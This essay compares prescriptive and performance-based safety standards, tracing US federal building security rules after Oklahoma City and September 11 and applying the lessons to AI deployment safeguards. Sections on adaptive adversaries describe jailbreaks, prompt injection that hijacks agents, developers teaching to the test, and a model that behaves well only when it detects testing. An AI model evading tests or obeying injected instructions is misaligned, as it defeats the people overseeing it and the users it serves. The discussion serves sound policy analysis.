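# Performance-based design standards for AI deployment and adversaries who adapt to them

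## Prescriptive rules, performance standards and adversaries who adapt

A prescriptive safety standard specifies the measures someone must take, such as a number of exit stairs or a type of filter. A performance standard specifies the result they must achieve and leaves the means to them. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces performance standards back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required house builders to make walls solid. Governments and AI companies face the same choice when they set conditions for releasing an AI system. They must also deal with people who want the protections to fail and will change tactics when blocked, which the writers of most building and pollution rules did not have to do.

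Australia's building code has both a prescriptive rule and a performance standard for exit stairs. The Australian Building Codes Board's *NCC 2022 Volume One* (2022) requires at least two exits from each storey, with a few exceptions, once a building's effective height passes 25 metres, which is about where fire brigade ladders stop being much use. An inspector can check this by counting. The Board also states the rule's aim, which is to give people time to get out before fire makes the evacuation routes untenable. Authorities accept a design that follows the prescribed details, called a "deemed-to-satisfy solution", without further proof, but a designer may also try to meet the aim another way.

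Counting won't settle whether that other way works, so engineers calculate two times. The available safe egress time (ASET) runs from ignition until conditions would incapacitate an occupant. The required safe egress time (RSET) is how long that occupant needs to reach a place of safety. Both definitions appear in Su (2022), *Review of Performance-Based Fire Safety Regulations in Selected Countries*, a Canadian government study of New Zealand's code. The design passes if

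ASET > RSET.

Under the Australian Building Codes Board's *NCC 2019 Volume One* (2019), an earlier edition of the code, the designer models a specified fire. The available safe egress time (ASET) ends when conditions two metres above the floor first cross a limit, usually the one for visibility. New Zealand sets conditions for carbon monoxide, heat and smoke, and these apply even if a fire safety system fails, according to the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Have your say on fire safety* (2024).

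The stair count is somewhat arbitrary. In England, the UK government's *Approved Document B volume 2 Buildings other than dwellings* (2019), in amendments that took effect on 30 September 2026, recommends more than one common stair in blocks of flats from 18 metres. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-54A-1006* uses the number of occupants instead of height, with three exits for a space that holds 501 to 1,000 people and four above that. Two stairs also don't help if both fill with smoke. The calculation gets closer to what people care about, but it is only as good as the engineer's assumptions about the fire and the crowd.

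Suppose a regulator wants to stop a chatbot from helping people make poisons. A prescriptive rule might require the company to run a named filter, a second program that checks every request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. A performance rule might describe an attacker, such as someone with a chemistry degree, an ordinary account and forty hours to spend, and require that this person fail to get usable help. An official can confirm in a minute that the filter is on, but this shows very little about whether it works. The performance rule addresses that question directly, but somebody has to define the attacker, which security designers call a design-basis threat, and real attackers may be cleverer or just different.

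### Three kinds of rule, and the ground between them

Regulators can also require an organisation to manage its risks without specifying either the measures or the result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of an organisation's work they apply to. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, apply to the organisation's actions, and performance rules apply to its outputs. Management-based rules apply to its planning. The organisation must study its own hazards and write down how it will control them, and it must usually also monitor the controls and keep records.

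One of their main examples is meat safety. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry firms to review each stage of their processing and find the points where they could control a hazard. Each firm sets its own limit and schedule of checks for each point, and must find and remove the cause when something exceeds the limit. It doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can review the plan and records later. Some management-based rules are much weaker. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires large users to write a plan for reducing their use but doesn't require them to follow it.

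Few rules are purely prescriptive or purely performance-based. Coglianese and colleagues report that participants in a 2002 workshop, researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, thought of the two types as ends of a spectrum. A rule's position on it depends on how much discretion the regulated party has. For example, a rule that vegetation beside a railway line must not become a fire hazard or block the view leaves the railway a lot of discretion. A rule that the vegetation must stay at least three feet from the track also specifies a result, but it leaves the railway hardly anything to decide.

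Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, a working paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, cite a US court that met the same problem with headlights, since requiring that a driver can see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. They reply that infrared might one day do the job more cheaply, which is a fair point and roughly the whole argument for performance standards. The extreme case is "Be safe," which people at the Federal Aviation Administration jokingly call the purest performance standard.

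A performance standard can also drift back towards prescription. A regulator may set an overall level of safety for a nuclear plant and then insist on one approved way of modelling it. According to an account by Coglianese that Montgomery and colleagues quote, US limits on nitrogen oxides from engines let manufacturers choose how to cut emissions, but the testing requirements grew until manufacturers needed teams of engineers just to understand them. Other rules deliberately combine prescription with performance standards. US passenger train cars must be designed so that parts of the car absorb a crash, and must also absorb a set amount of the impact in crash tests. Some rules include an "equivalency clause", which lets a firm use its own design if it can show that the design performs as well as the prescribed one.

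The chatbot rules also fall on this spectrum. "Run a filter that blocks 99% of the requests on this list" is a performance standard for the filter, but as a way to keep people from getting help with poisons, it's closer to a prescriptive rule like the three feet of clearance.

### What each kind costs, and what the regulator has to know

The usual argument for performance standards is economic. Firms know their own operations better than the regulator does, so a firm that may choose its method will look for the cheapest one that works, and it can switch when a better one appears. A rule that prescribes a technology still requires it after it is out of date, and guarantees its sellers a market. Since 1993 US presidents have told agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible.

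Prescriptive rules appeal mainly because they offer certainty. A firm that installs the required device knows it has complied, and an inspector can confirm it with a checklist. Small firms may prefer instructions to the expense of working out their own solution. Some participants in the 2002 workshop thought prescription might suit high-risk fields in which existing technology is known to work. Others pointed out that a prescriptive rule can offer only the appearance of safety, because nobody may ever have examined how much safety it delivers. But performance standards can also increase risk. Coglianese and colleagues report one participant's warning that a firm free to choose its own means can hit its target in a way that creates new or larger risks.

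Much of the choice comes down to what the regulator is able to find out. To write a good prescriptive rule it has to know which measures work across all the firms it regulates, and that is feasible if the firms are alike and their technology is stable. A performance rule requires it to measure the result at a bearable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules come into their own when the regulator can do neither. It then relies on what the firms know about their own hazards, and takes on the job of telling a serious plan from paperwork. (AI developers differ from one another and change their systems constantly, and the harms people worry about most are hard to measure, so the argument has an obvious pull there.)

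Measuring the result is hardest for rare disasters. A monitor can take readings in a smokestack all day, but a regulator can't measure a reactor meltdown that hasn't happened. The regulator has to rely on predictions from models full of assumptions, such as how people react to a fire alarm. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm, without necessarily being dishonest, interprets its own model in a way that favors its own design. A partial remedy, which Coglianese and colleagues also describe, is to watch for early signs of trouble, such as the number of times a nuclear plant shuts down in a year.

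The evidence for performance standards is thin, even though official policy firmly favours them. Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature and asked both the participants and an international mailing list, but could not find one systematic study that compared performance standards with other kinds of rule. By 2019 Montgomery and colleagues, who favour performance standards, could list a handful of studies of particular programmes, several of them discouraging. New Zealand's flexible building regime produced worse outcomes because it lacked accountability, and giving US petrol refiners a choice of how to comply did not lower ozone pollution. Su describes another problem in New Zealand that matters for anyone drafting an AI standard. The early code was mostly qualitative, so a designer with an unusual idea had trouble proving that it complied and depended heavily on how experts interpreted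 the words. A revision in 2012 put numbers on half of the fire criteria.

### Why an adversary differs from an earthquake

Everything so far assumes a hazard, such as an earthquake, that doesn't respond to the design. An attacker can study the design before acting, so the risk has to be calculated differently.

Suppose a building has ten entrances. Nine stop a threat 99 times in 100, but the tenth, a loading dock, stops it only half the time. A hazard that strikes an entrance at random gets through with probability (9 × 0.01 + 0.5) / 10, or about 6%. An intruder who has walked around the building goes to the loading dock and gets in half the time. If the owner spends heavily to make the other nine entrances perfect, the hazard's chance of getting through falls to 5%, but the intruder's remains 50%.

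More generally, the chance of failure is the sum of *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ over all the routes, where *q*ᵢ is the chance that the hazard takes route *i* and *f*ᵢ is the chance that the protection on that route fails. For accidental fires, an engineer can estimate the *q*s from records, and they stay roughly the same when the design changes. They may shift as buildings deteriorate or people put them to new uses, but installing sprinklers doesn't make a fire start somewhere else. Against an adversary, the *q*s depend on the *f*s. In the worst case the adversary always takes the weakest route, and the chance of failure is the largest *f*ᵢ instead of a weighted average. Real attackers have limited budgets and blind spots, and sometimes lose their nerve, so the chance of failure will usually lie somewhere between the average and the maximum, though it is hard to say in advance exactly where.

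Records of past attacks also lose much of their value, because the attackers were responding to past defences. Repeated attempts are another problem, especially for software. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Attempts on a real system wouldn't be independent, and the company might close the account after the tenth. Still, a chatbot user can try again in a few seconds, much more easily than a burglar can.

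### Who can adapt to an AI standard

The obvious adversaries are outside attackers, who target safeguards, the measures that keep a deployed AI system from being misused or acting harmfully, such as the filter described above. An attacker may look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. If the model works as an agent, reading web pages or email and acting on a user's behalf, an attacker may instead try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. The user of a hijacked agent may have done nothing wrong and may never find out about the attack.

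Developers also adapt, because they have to pass the test. Montgomery and colleagues borrow a distinction between three parts of a performance standard: the requirement (the quality the regulator wants), the criterion (the number that stands for it) and the test (the procedure that produces the number). A firm can sometimes improve the number without improving the quality, which they call "teaching to the test". Their example of outright cheating is Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars perform differently during emissions tests. An AI developer could do something much milder with a similar effect. If it knows which attacks the examiners use, it can train the model to refuse those but not similar ones, perhaps without intending to game the test.

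The AI model under test may itself behave differently during the test, a problem with no counterpart in building, where a steel beam carries the same load whether or not an inspector is present. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently under test because people wrote software to make them do so. But a model's behaviour comes largely from training, which could leave it behaving one way on inputs that resemble a test and another way in ordinary use, without anybody having planned it. A sufficiently capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. In either case, the test result could be misleading even if the developer is entirely honest.

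The value of a test result depends a good deal on the kind of test. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and may revise the attack. Both can report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, but the same rate means different things in each. A rate of 1% on a static test means that the defence stopped 99% of the attacks on a list, and adversaries who can get hold of that list will try something else. An adaptive test comes closer to what they will do, but it costs more, and its result depends on how skilled and persistent the testers were. It also doesn't by itself stop a developer from preparing for those particular testers, or a model from behaving differently when they are around. The main question for any performance standard on AI deployment is therefore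 whether passing the test still predicts protection once adversaries have adapted.

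## How building standards changed after Oklahoma City and September 11

Before 1995 the US government had no common security standard for its own buildings and no central record of how each was protected. On 19 April that year a truck bomb destroyed the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people, including 19 children. That bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to new standards, but different people wrote them, for different buildings. The federal government sets security rules for the buildings where its civilian employees work, and it can consider who might want to attack each one. States and cities regulate most other buildings, usually by adopting a model code that has to suit both a dentist's office and a skyscraper.

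### The 1995 list

The day after the Oklahoma City bombing, President Clinton told the Justice Department to assess how vulnerable federal office buildings were and to report in sixty days. The US Marshals Service had a committee of security specialists draw up standards while marshals and staff from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, visited more than 1,200 typical office buildings to check their existing protection. The resulting report, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Vulnerability Assessment of Federal Facilities* (1995), proposed 52 minimum standards for the perimeter, the entrances, the interior and security planning. Most were prescriptive, calling for specific measures such as high-security locks, backup lighting and X-ray screening of mail.

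A building's security level determined which standards applied. Level I was an office with ten or fewer federal employees, such as a military recruiting office in a shopping centre. Level II had 11 to 150 employees, Level III had 151 to 450, and Level IV, which included the Murrah Building, had more than 450. Level V was for places like the Pentagon, where the agency inside decided on its own security. Floor space and contact with the public also affected a building's level.

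The study came out in June 1995. Its cover is dated 28 June, as is the press release that announced it, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Recommendations for Upgrading Federal Building Security* (1995). On the same day, Clinton (1995), in *Memorandum on Upgrading Security at Federal Facilities*, ordered agencies to start meeting the new standards. Neale (2013), in *Performance-Based Design for Arson Threats*, a thesis by a US National Fire Academy official that traces the history of these standards, dates the study to October 1995. That date may come from a mix-up with the committee that Clinton set up that month to carry on the work.

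Neale mainly objects to the thresholds. The department put a building with 150 employees in Level II and a building with 151 in Level III, and never explained why it drew the line there. He's right that the number looks arbitrary, but any line will separate two nearly identical buildings, and the department did say that officials would adjust the final level for threat intelligence, crime statistics and the agency's mission. The bigger problem is that nobody showed how the danger to a building depends on its headcount.

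The list also left room for judgment. For each level, the department marked a measure as a minimum standard, desirable, not applicable, or dependent on an evaluation of the particular building. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reprinted the chart in *Building Security*. Video cameras with recording were a minimum standard at Levels IV and V but depended on an evaluation at Levels II and III. Concrete or steel perimeter barriers, probably the most obvious defence against a truck bomb, weren't a minimum standard at any level. They were desirable at Level III and depended on an evaluation at Levels IV and V. *Minimum Security Standards for Level III Federal Facilities*, a copy of part of the list in the federal rules on records, requires control of a building's own parking but marks control of adjacent parking as desirable.

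Of the 347 Level IV buildings in the survey, only 15% X-rayed incoming mail and packages, and 46% met the parking standard. The department estimated that equipping a typical Level IV building that had none of the measures would cost just over $3 million. Clinton's order required upgrades only "where feasible", and a committee of the agencies in each building decided what was feasible.

Neale reports that a witness told Congress in 1998 that about 90% of some 8,000 planned upgrades were in place. An official from the General Accounting Office (GAO) testified that year that the GSA had set no specific goals for the programme, such as fewer thefts or unauthorised entries, and had no systematic way to evaluate it. The government therefore couldn't tell how much safer the new cameras and locks had made anyone.

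### From headcounts to a defined threat

President Clinton created the Interagency Security Committee (ISC) on 19 October 1995 to set security standards for civilian federal buildings and oversee how agencies applied them. In 2002 the GAO found that the committee had made little or no progress on several of its duties, including developing a strategy for making sure that agencies complied.

In 1997, the GSA wrote its own criteria for new, heavily renovated and long-leased buildings. The criteria used four grades of protection, A to D, instead of the five levels. The grade depended on what the building symbolised, how important its work was, what its loss would mean and whether anyone had made a credible threat. Each part of the building got its own grade. Neale gives the example of a hypothetical building with very little local crime, a limited bomb threat and a verified chemical threat with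 serious consequences. Its windows and mechanical systems need grade D, but its interior walls need only grade B because the bomb is the only one of these threats that affects them.

Threat analysis set the level of protection, but designers then had to look up the measures for that level, and many of those were prescriptive. For example, the water main for fire protection had to be encased, buried or 50 feet away from high-threat areas such as loading docks, so that a single blast couldn't cut off the supply. The criteria didn't give the size of the blast, so a designer couldn't show that 40 feet would do, or even that 50 feet was enough.

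The ISC's first design criteria for new federal offices and major renovations are dated 28 May 2001, so they were not a response to September 11. They partly reversed earlier progress by returning to the 1995 levels and leaving out the GSA's judgements about symbolism and threat. This was strange, because GSA and State Department officials had rejected rigid prescription at a symposium they held in 1999 and asked for a performance-based approach. The criteria dealt mainly with explosives and set requirements for stronger glazing, distance from the street, control of vehicles and the position of air intakes.

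A National Research Council panel found that the criteria mixed objectives, prescriptive requirements and references to industry standards, which made it hard to tell which requirement served which objective. The panel proposed a performance-based framework but wanted to keep prescriptive rules for much of the design process. Existing buildings stayed under the 1995 list, according to Title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Agencies in rented offices complained that neither approach suited them, since a tenant renting 10,000 square feet can't move the building back from the street. They got separate standards in 2004.

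In 2008 the Interagency Security Committee replaced the headcount levels with a points system, which it kept with small changes in *The Risk Management Process* (2024). Officials give a building one to four points for each of five factors: the importance of its mission, its symbolism, its population, its size and the threat to its tenants. A total of 5 to 7 points means Level I, 8 to 12 Level II, 13 to 17 Level III and 18 to 20 Level IV. Officials can then raise or lower the result by one level for reasons the scoring doesn't cover.

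This reduces the threshold problem but doesn't remove it. A building with 250 people that scores 2 for mission, 3 for symbolism, 2 for population, 2 for size and 3 for threat has a total of 12, which makes it Level II. One more person raises the population score to 3 and the total to 13, and the building becomes Level III. The committee writes that using several factors "all but prevents" such jumps, which is fair for most buildings but not for one at a threshold. Its example of a small change that could affect the population score, a rise from 150 to 151 employees, seems to be left over from 1995. Under the current table, both numbers fall between 101 and 250, so the score would stay the same.

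The larger change came in April 2010, when the ISC issued its *Physical Security Criteria for Federal Facilities* together with a design-basis threat. The criteria replaced the 1995 list, the 2001 design criteria and the standards for rented space. The accompanying threat document described the attacks a building might face, 29 at first and 31 in a later version, from robbery to bombs. The committee's reason for a separate document was that earlier standards had followed well-publicised past attacks, so the government was designing "tomorrow's facilities to meet yesterday's threats". A new federal building can take seven to ten years from the first decision to the day people move in. If the threat has its own document, officials can update it without rewriting everything else. (The same arrangement would make sense for AI, where attacks change much faster than that.)

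Under the 2010 criteria, each building started with a baseline level of protection that matched its security level. A committee of its tenants then assessed the full list of threats to decide whether the baseline was enough. If it wasn't, they worked out what level the building needed and whether it was achievable. If it wasn't achievable, they had to adopt the highest level that was, and then either look for another building or accept the remaining risk. Threat analysis now determined how much protection a building needed, but the committee still chose the measures from a table.

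Neale calls this combination "irrational". That seems too strong, since a doctor can make a careful diagnosis and then prescribe a standard drug. But someone must have tested the drug, and Neale found no way to evaluate many of the listed measures against a given threat. Some entries stated a result, such as keeping unauthorised people away from the valves on hazardous materials. Others just required compliance with existing regulations. Many of the threats were also too vague. The mail-bomb scenario gave a minimum charge, so an engineer could calculate the blast, but the arson scenario left out the size of the device, the fuel and the distance from the building, so Neale modelled fires himself.

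In August 2013 the committee combined its separate standards into one document, the *Risk Management Process*, which it has revised three times since, most recently in July 2024. Under the 2024 edition, officials determine a building's level and baseline, assess its risks, choose a strategy, carry it out and measure whether it works. The baseline now applies only until officials assess the building, as with a new lease or a building still being designed. After that, the building must have the protection its risks require, or its tenants must document why they accept less. Protection can't fall below a prescribed minimum, whatever the assessment finds. Officials must repeat the assessment every three years for buildings at Levels III to V and every five years for the others.

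The 2024 standard is therefore not quite a performance standard, even though the threat largely determines how much protection a building needs. It prescribes a minimum level of protection, a list of measures (in a restricted appendix) and a process of assessment, documentation and review. Tenants who cannot afford the protection they need can still comply by recording that they accept the risk. This makes the standard closer to the management-based regulation of American meat plants than to a rule that a building must withstand a particular attack.

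An executive order of November 2023 strengthened the process by requiring each agency to name a senior official responsible for compliance. The system looked much the same in 2025. That year, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which chairs the committee, listed the *Risk Management Process* among the committee's standards on its web page *Interagency Security Committee*. The page also described a subcommittee that updates the design-basis threat annually.

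### What changed for ordinary buildings

The main document for other buildings is the International Building Code, a largely prescriptive model code from the International Code Council, an association whose members vote on changes. The code's first edition was less than a year old on September 11. The International Code Council's *The International Building Code since 9/11* explains that codes of this kind had been indirectly based on a single, usually accidental, fire. In a tall building, the plan was to evacuate the floor on fire, two floors above it and two below. After September 11, people questioned whether that was enough and asked what happens when firefighters need the same stairs as the people coming down.

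Several investigations followed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) studied the damage, and a New York City task force made 21 recommendations in February 2003. The most influential investigation was by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, which published its final report on the twin towers in December 2005. Its 30 recommendations covered structural strength, fire resistance, active protection such as sprinklers, evacuation, emergency response, and professional practice and training. Two of the Council's committees, including one on terrorism-resistant buildings, turned recommendations into proposed rules. The 2009 edition of the code was the first to include the resulting changes.

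Many of the new rules depend on height, as the International Code Council's *Building Safety Codes Changed as a Result of 9/11* sets out:

| Height of building | New requirement |
|---|---|
| More than 75 feet (23 m) | Fireproofing that impacts and explosions are less likely to dislodge |
| More than 120 feet (37 m) | Lifts that firefighters can use to reach a fire |
| More than 420 feet (128 m) | An additional exit stair, or lifts that occupants can use to evacuate |
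| More than 420 feet (128 m) | A higher standard of fire resistance |

The Council also lists impact-resistant walls around lift shafts and exit stairs, glowing markings that show the way down when both the main and backup lights fail, and systems that let emergency crews use their radios indoors. Most of these are prescriptive rules that an inspector can check without knowing anything about terrorism. The fireproofing rule sets a performance standard for how firmly the sprayed coating must stick to the steel, though the coating itself is still a prescribed feature of the building.

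The extra stair requirement comes closest to allowing a choice of method, because a designer may provide evacuation lifts instead. Carl Baldassarra, who chaired one of the committees, wrote in 2011 that such lifts could empty a building of any height in less than an hour. Few owners have installed them, partly because the public has spent decades learning not to use lifts in a fire. Firefighters' lifts are more common, and the code now requires at least two in buildings above the 120-foot threshold.

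Proposals on structural integrity had less success in the building code itself. Some of the rejected proposals went to other bodies, including the engineers responsible for the national standard on structural loads. According to *Building Regulation and Terrorism Risk*, a chapter of the guide FEMA 429, that standard already discussed progressive collapse, in which one failure spreads through a building, but had no design criteria for preventing it.

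The 420-foot line has some of the same problems as the 150-employee line. The Council's reason for treating very tall buildings differently is that, above some height, crews on the ground can no longer support them effectively. This explains why there should be a line, but not why it should be at 420 feet instead of 400. Height is also a crude measure of whether someone might attack a building, since the Murrah Building was attacked even though it was not a skyscraper.

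The Council had published a separate performance code in 2001, the first in the United States, but it made the main changes after the attacks in its prescriptive code. Performance-based methods made more progress in voluntary guidance, such as a 2013 guide to fire safety in very tall buildings from the Society of Fire Protection Engineers.

### Should an ordinary code deal with terrorism?

Thompson and Bank (2007), in *Risk Perception in Performance-Based Building Design and Applications to Terrorism-Resistant Design*, argued that prescriptive requirements were unlikely to be entirely effective against terrorism, because it keeps changing and is "target-specific", while most hazards depend on location. Two neighbouring offices face much the same earthquake risk, but if one houses a controversial agency, it faces a greater risk of being bombed. A rule that treats the two alike will probably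 lead to too much spending on one or too little on the other. Thompson and Bank thought performance-based codes looked more promising.

A performance code has to specify what the building must withstand. Gary Lewis, who chaired the Code Council's committee on terrorism-resistant buildings, said that the effects of terror attacks are "neither quantifiable nor predictable" and depend on the skill and resources of the attackers. If he is right, a performance standard still involves guesswork, because its writers must guess which attack to plan for instead of which stairs to require. The federal government chooses an attack anyway and revises the choice regularly, which seems reasonable for a landlord with access to intelligence reports. A city inspector would have a much harder time defending that choice to the owner of an office block.

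Others doubted that ordinary codes should deal with the worst attacks. Bukowski (2004), in *Building Regulatory Systems in a Post-September 11 World*, reported that most regulators quickly rejected any requirement that buildings withstand a fully loaded airliner. He thought engineers were discussing fire resistance and collapse before anyone had settled the policy questions, such as which buildings count as targets and what to do about existing ones. The Code Council later wrote, similarly, that a building code can't address a threat to national security.

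FEMA was more open to regulation. It meant its chapter to help officials start writing rules against terrorism, but warned that they would have to show the rules were worth the cost, and that some jurisdictions require a formal cost-benefit analysis. Rules for new construction would be the easiest to pass but would not change existing buildings. Zoning could reach further, but at the extreme it could make a commercial district look like a military base.

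The cost-benefit test is hard to pass when attacks are rare. Suppose the Justice Department's $3 million package would prevent $500 million (an invented figure) in harm if somebody attacked the building. The package pays for itself if the chance of an attack during its lifetime is above 3/500, or 0.6%. To break even, there would have to be about two attacks across the 347 Level IV buildings in the 1995 survey, or 600 across 100,000 ordinary office buildings. Even this calculation overstates the package's value, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't just pick another building.

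A rule that also helps in accidents has a much better chance of being adopted. FEMA pointed out that existing codes did not address bomb blast, but that earthquake rules made structures tougher and hurricane rules made windows stronger, and both might help in an explosion. The changes after September 11 also have this advantage. An extra stair is useful whether a fire is an accident or an attack, so nobody has to estimate the chance of another September 11 to justify some of its cost.

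However, this approach has a blind spot for arson. Federal officials listed arson among their threats but didn't define it well enough to design against. The 2010 federal criteria left fire protection to ordinary building codes, and the 2024 edition still does. Those codes were written mostly with accidents in mind, and the Code Council acknowledges that they historically didn't usually consider arson.

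The attacks led to more prescriptive rules for ordinary buildings. Federal buildings instead got a process for matching listed measures to a defined threat, with the option of accepting the risk. The federal treatment of vehicle bombs comes closest to a real performance standard, because the design-basis threat specifies the size of the device and engineers can calculate what the blast would do to the building.

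## How a performance standard for resisting attack is built

A performance standard for resisting attack has to set the size of the threat, as the federal design-basis threat does for bombs, how much damage is acceptable, and how a designer can prove that a building will suffer no more than that. The National Research Council's *A Performance-Based Approach to Security and Blast-Mitigating Building Design* (2003), by a committee that reviewed the federal design criteria of 2001, combined these parts in a structure borrowed from the International Code Council's performance code. The committee didn't recommend its own version, whose wording was "for illustration only", and thought the government should set the real goals and criteria. It mainly wanted to show that setting up such a formal system "is not a simple matter".

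The framework has eight levels, from a goal in plain language down to the tests and calculations that check a particular design. Each level should follow from the one above it, so that anyone can trace the thickness of a beam back to the reason for it.

### From a goal to a missing column

The committee's sample goal is to protect a building's occupants from death and injury by violence "that may reasonably be expected", and to limit the damage such violence does to the building and the work done there. The committee left out technical terms because people who aren't engineers have to understand the goal, but the goal alone is too general for an engineer to work out something like the size of a beam.

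The next level down is the functional statement, which describes what the building has to do. In the committee's example for life safety, no structural element may fail in a way that injures people under the loads determined by a risk assessment of that building. Property and the agency's work have separate statements, because a building that everyone escapes from may still be unusable afterward.

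The level below that is the performance requirement, which an engineer can check. If the goal is to limit mass casualties, the requirement is to prevent progressive collapse, in which a local failure spreads and can kill people on floors the explosion never reached. The committee's sample wording is more definite and requires that the loss of one primary column not lead to a progressive collapse.

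An engineer can show that a design meets this requirement by the alternate path method, which means deleting a column from a model of the building and calculating whether the load it carried can reach the ground another way. Say the columns stand 30 feet apart. With one gone, the beams on either side of it have to act as a single beam 60 feet long. For a simple beam with an evenly spread load, the greatest bending moment (the turning effect that the beam has to resist) is

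*wL*²/8,

where *w* is the load per foot and *L* is the length. Doubling *L* makes the moment four times as large, and an ordinary beam may not be able to take that.

In *Defensive Design*, an article for steel designers, Shipe and Carter suggest putting the columns closer together, making the framing heavier or building one very strong storey that other floors can hang from. A courthouse in Seattle has steel cables around its perimeter for the same purpose. The designer may choose any of these as long as the calculation works.

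Shipe and Carter nevertheless call column removal a prescriptive criterion, because it doesn't require anyone to work out what a real bomb would do to the column. They reserve the term "performance-based" for designs against a threat that somebody has defined and modelled. Both labels make sense, since the rule fixes the damage but lets the designer choose the structure. A practical advantage of the rule is that the calculation is the same whether the building loses its column to a bomb, a lorry or a gas explosion. But a larger bomb might destroy two columns, and a calculation with one column missing doesn't show what would happen if two were lost.

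### Choosing the load

Nobody can predict the largest load a building will ever face, so the committee's framework uses a design load, which is one that the writers of the standard can reasonably expect. The designer has to design for that load and isn't responsible for anything worse. For an attack, the design-basis threat serves the same purpose. The designer also needs to know how far from the building the bomb will be.

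Shipe and Carter give the formula that engineers use to combine the two numbers into a "scaled distance":

*Z* = *R* / *W*^(1/3),

where *R* is the distance from the explosion and *W* is its size, expressed as an equivalent weight of TNT. Similar explosions with the same *Z* produce similar blast waves. Twice the distance therefore makes up for eight times the explosive, which explains why the federal criteria put so much weight on keeping vehicles away from buildings. The peak pressure is the same in both cases, but the larger blast lasts about twice as long. This is why the committee's sample requirement for outside walls has one number for pressure and another for impulse, which is pressure added up over time. It left both numbers as letters for the government to fill in.

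Earthquake engineers, who developed much of this approach, can do something more ambitious. Whittaker, Hamburger and colleagues, in *Performance-Based Engineering of Buildings and Infrastructure for Extreme Loadings*, describe a method for estimating how often a building will suffer a given loss. In simplified form,

yearly rate of loss = Σ λᵢ × *P*(loss | event *i*),

where λᵢ is the average number of earthquakes of size *i* per year at that site, and *P* is the chance that such an earthquake causes the loss. The full method splits *P* into steps, from the shaking to the response of the structure, then to the damage, then to the cost in deaths, money and lost time.

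Whittaker and colleagues think much of this carries over to bombs, with the size and position of the charge replacing the strength of the shaking. Geologists can estimate λᵢ, the rate of strong earthquakes at a site, but there is no comparable rate for truck bombs outside a particular courthouse. Whittaker and colleagues' comparison of the two fields lists yearly loss as a basis for decisions about earthquakes but not about blast. With a design-basis threat, officials avoid the need for a rate by choosing one event, and the engineer calculates only *P*. The result is useful, but it shows only what would happen in that attack, not how safe the building is overall.

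A lot then depends on choosing the right event. Neale, who studied arson against federal buildings, found 48 articles on whether performance-based design was suitable for dealing with arson. The answer was yes in ten, no in 14 and that it depended on the situation in 24. An accurate account of the fire was a critical consideration in 34 of the 48.

### How much damage to accept

The committee's fourth level sorts buildings into performance groups so that officials can set the same expectations for similar buildings. The committee suggested starting with the Justice Department's 1995 security levels, but doing so would have kept the arbitrary headcounts.

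The fifth level is the performance level, which is the amount of damage people will tolerate under the design load. The committee described four such amounts. At the mildest, the structure is undamaged, the building is safe to occupy and there are a few minor injuries. At the most severe, the building may be beyond repair and too dangerous to re-enter, although its main parts still hold up the weight above them. The committee wrote that this level involves "a high likelihood of single life loss" and a moderate likelihood of several deaths. People who write prescriptive rules also tolerate deaths, but they never have to state how many.

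A matrix combines the groups, the levels and the size of the event. The committee adapted its version from the Code Council's 2001 performance code, which Neale sets out as follows. Each cell gives the most damage the code tolerates, and the code treats larger events as rarer.

| Type of building | Small event | Medium event | Large event | Very large event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I: farm buildings, minor storage | Moderate | High | Severe | Severe |
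| Group II: most buildings | Mild | Moderate | High | Severe |
| Group III: schools, jails, large gatherings | Mild | Mild | Moderate | High |
| Group IV: hospitals, fire stations, critical defence | Mild | Mild | Mild | Moderate |

After a large event, an ordinary office is allowed high damage, but a fire station is allowed only mild damage. Neale thinks federal buildings are closest to Groups III and IV. The International Code Council's 2024 edition still links the damage it tolerates to the size of the event.

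The matrix is more informative than a single pass mark because it covers several sizes of event, including ones that the building isn't expected to survive unharmed. It also distinguishes the threat from the level of protection. The 2001 federal criteria rated both as "low", "medium/low", "medium" or "higher", so a designer who read "medium" had to work out which one it meant. The committee proposed pairs such as "large/rare" for threats. These remove the ambiguity, but they treat larger threats as rarer, which needn't be true of bombs.

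### Numbers, accepted designs and proof

A standard may describe tolerable damage in words, but the committee held that design and evaluation require numbers. An engineer can't compare a computer model's output with the phrase "moderate damage". In Neale's example from fire safety, the aim is to confine a fire to the room where it starts, and one criterion might be that the air in neighbouring rooms stays below 57°C, which people can survive. A designer can calculate that temperature and an official can check it.

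A precise number can still be a guess. Hamburger, one of Whittaker's co-authors, criticised the American earthquake guidelines of the 1990s because many of their limits rested on engineers' judgement instead of laboratory data. Many engineers thought the guidelines were too cautious, but nobody had established whether buildings that followed them would perform as intended.

The designer can then comply either by working out a new solution and proving that it meets the criteria, or by following a prescribed, deemed-to-satisfy solution. Most performance codes allow a mixture, since an unusual lobby might need its own analysis while the offices above it can follow the prescribed solution.

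Code writers often take the prescribed designs from the prescriptive code that the performance standard replaced. These designs are familiar, but nobody may ever have measured what they achieve, or the new standard may have a goal that the old code didn't. The committee pointed out that laboratories test building materials and components with differing and sometimes unrealistic fires. It's hard to say how safe a whole building assembled from the tested parts is.

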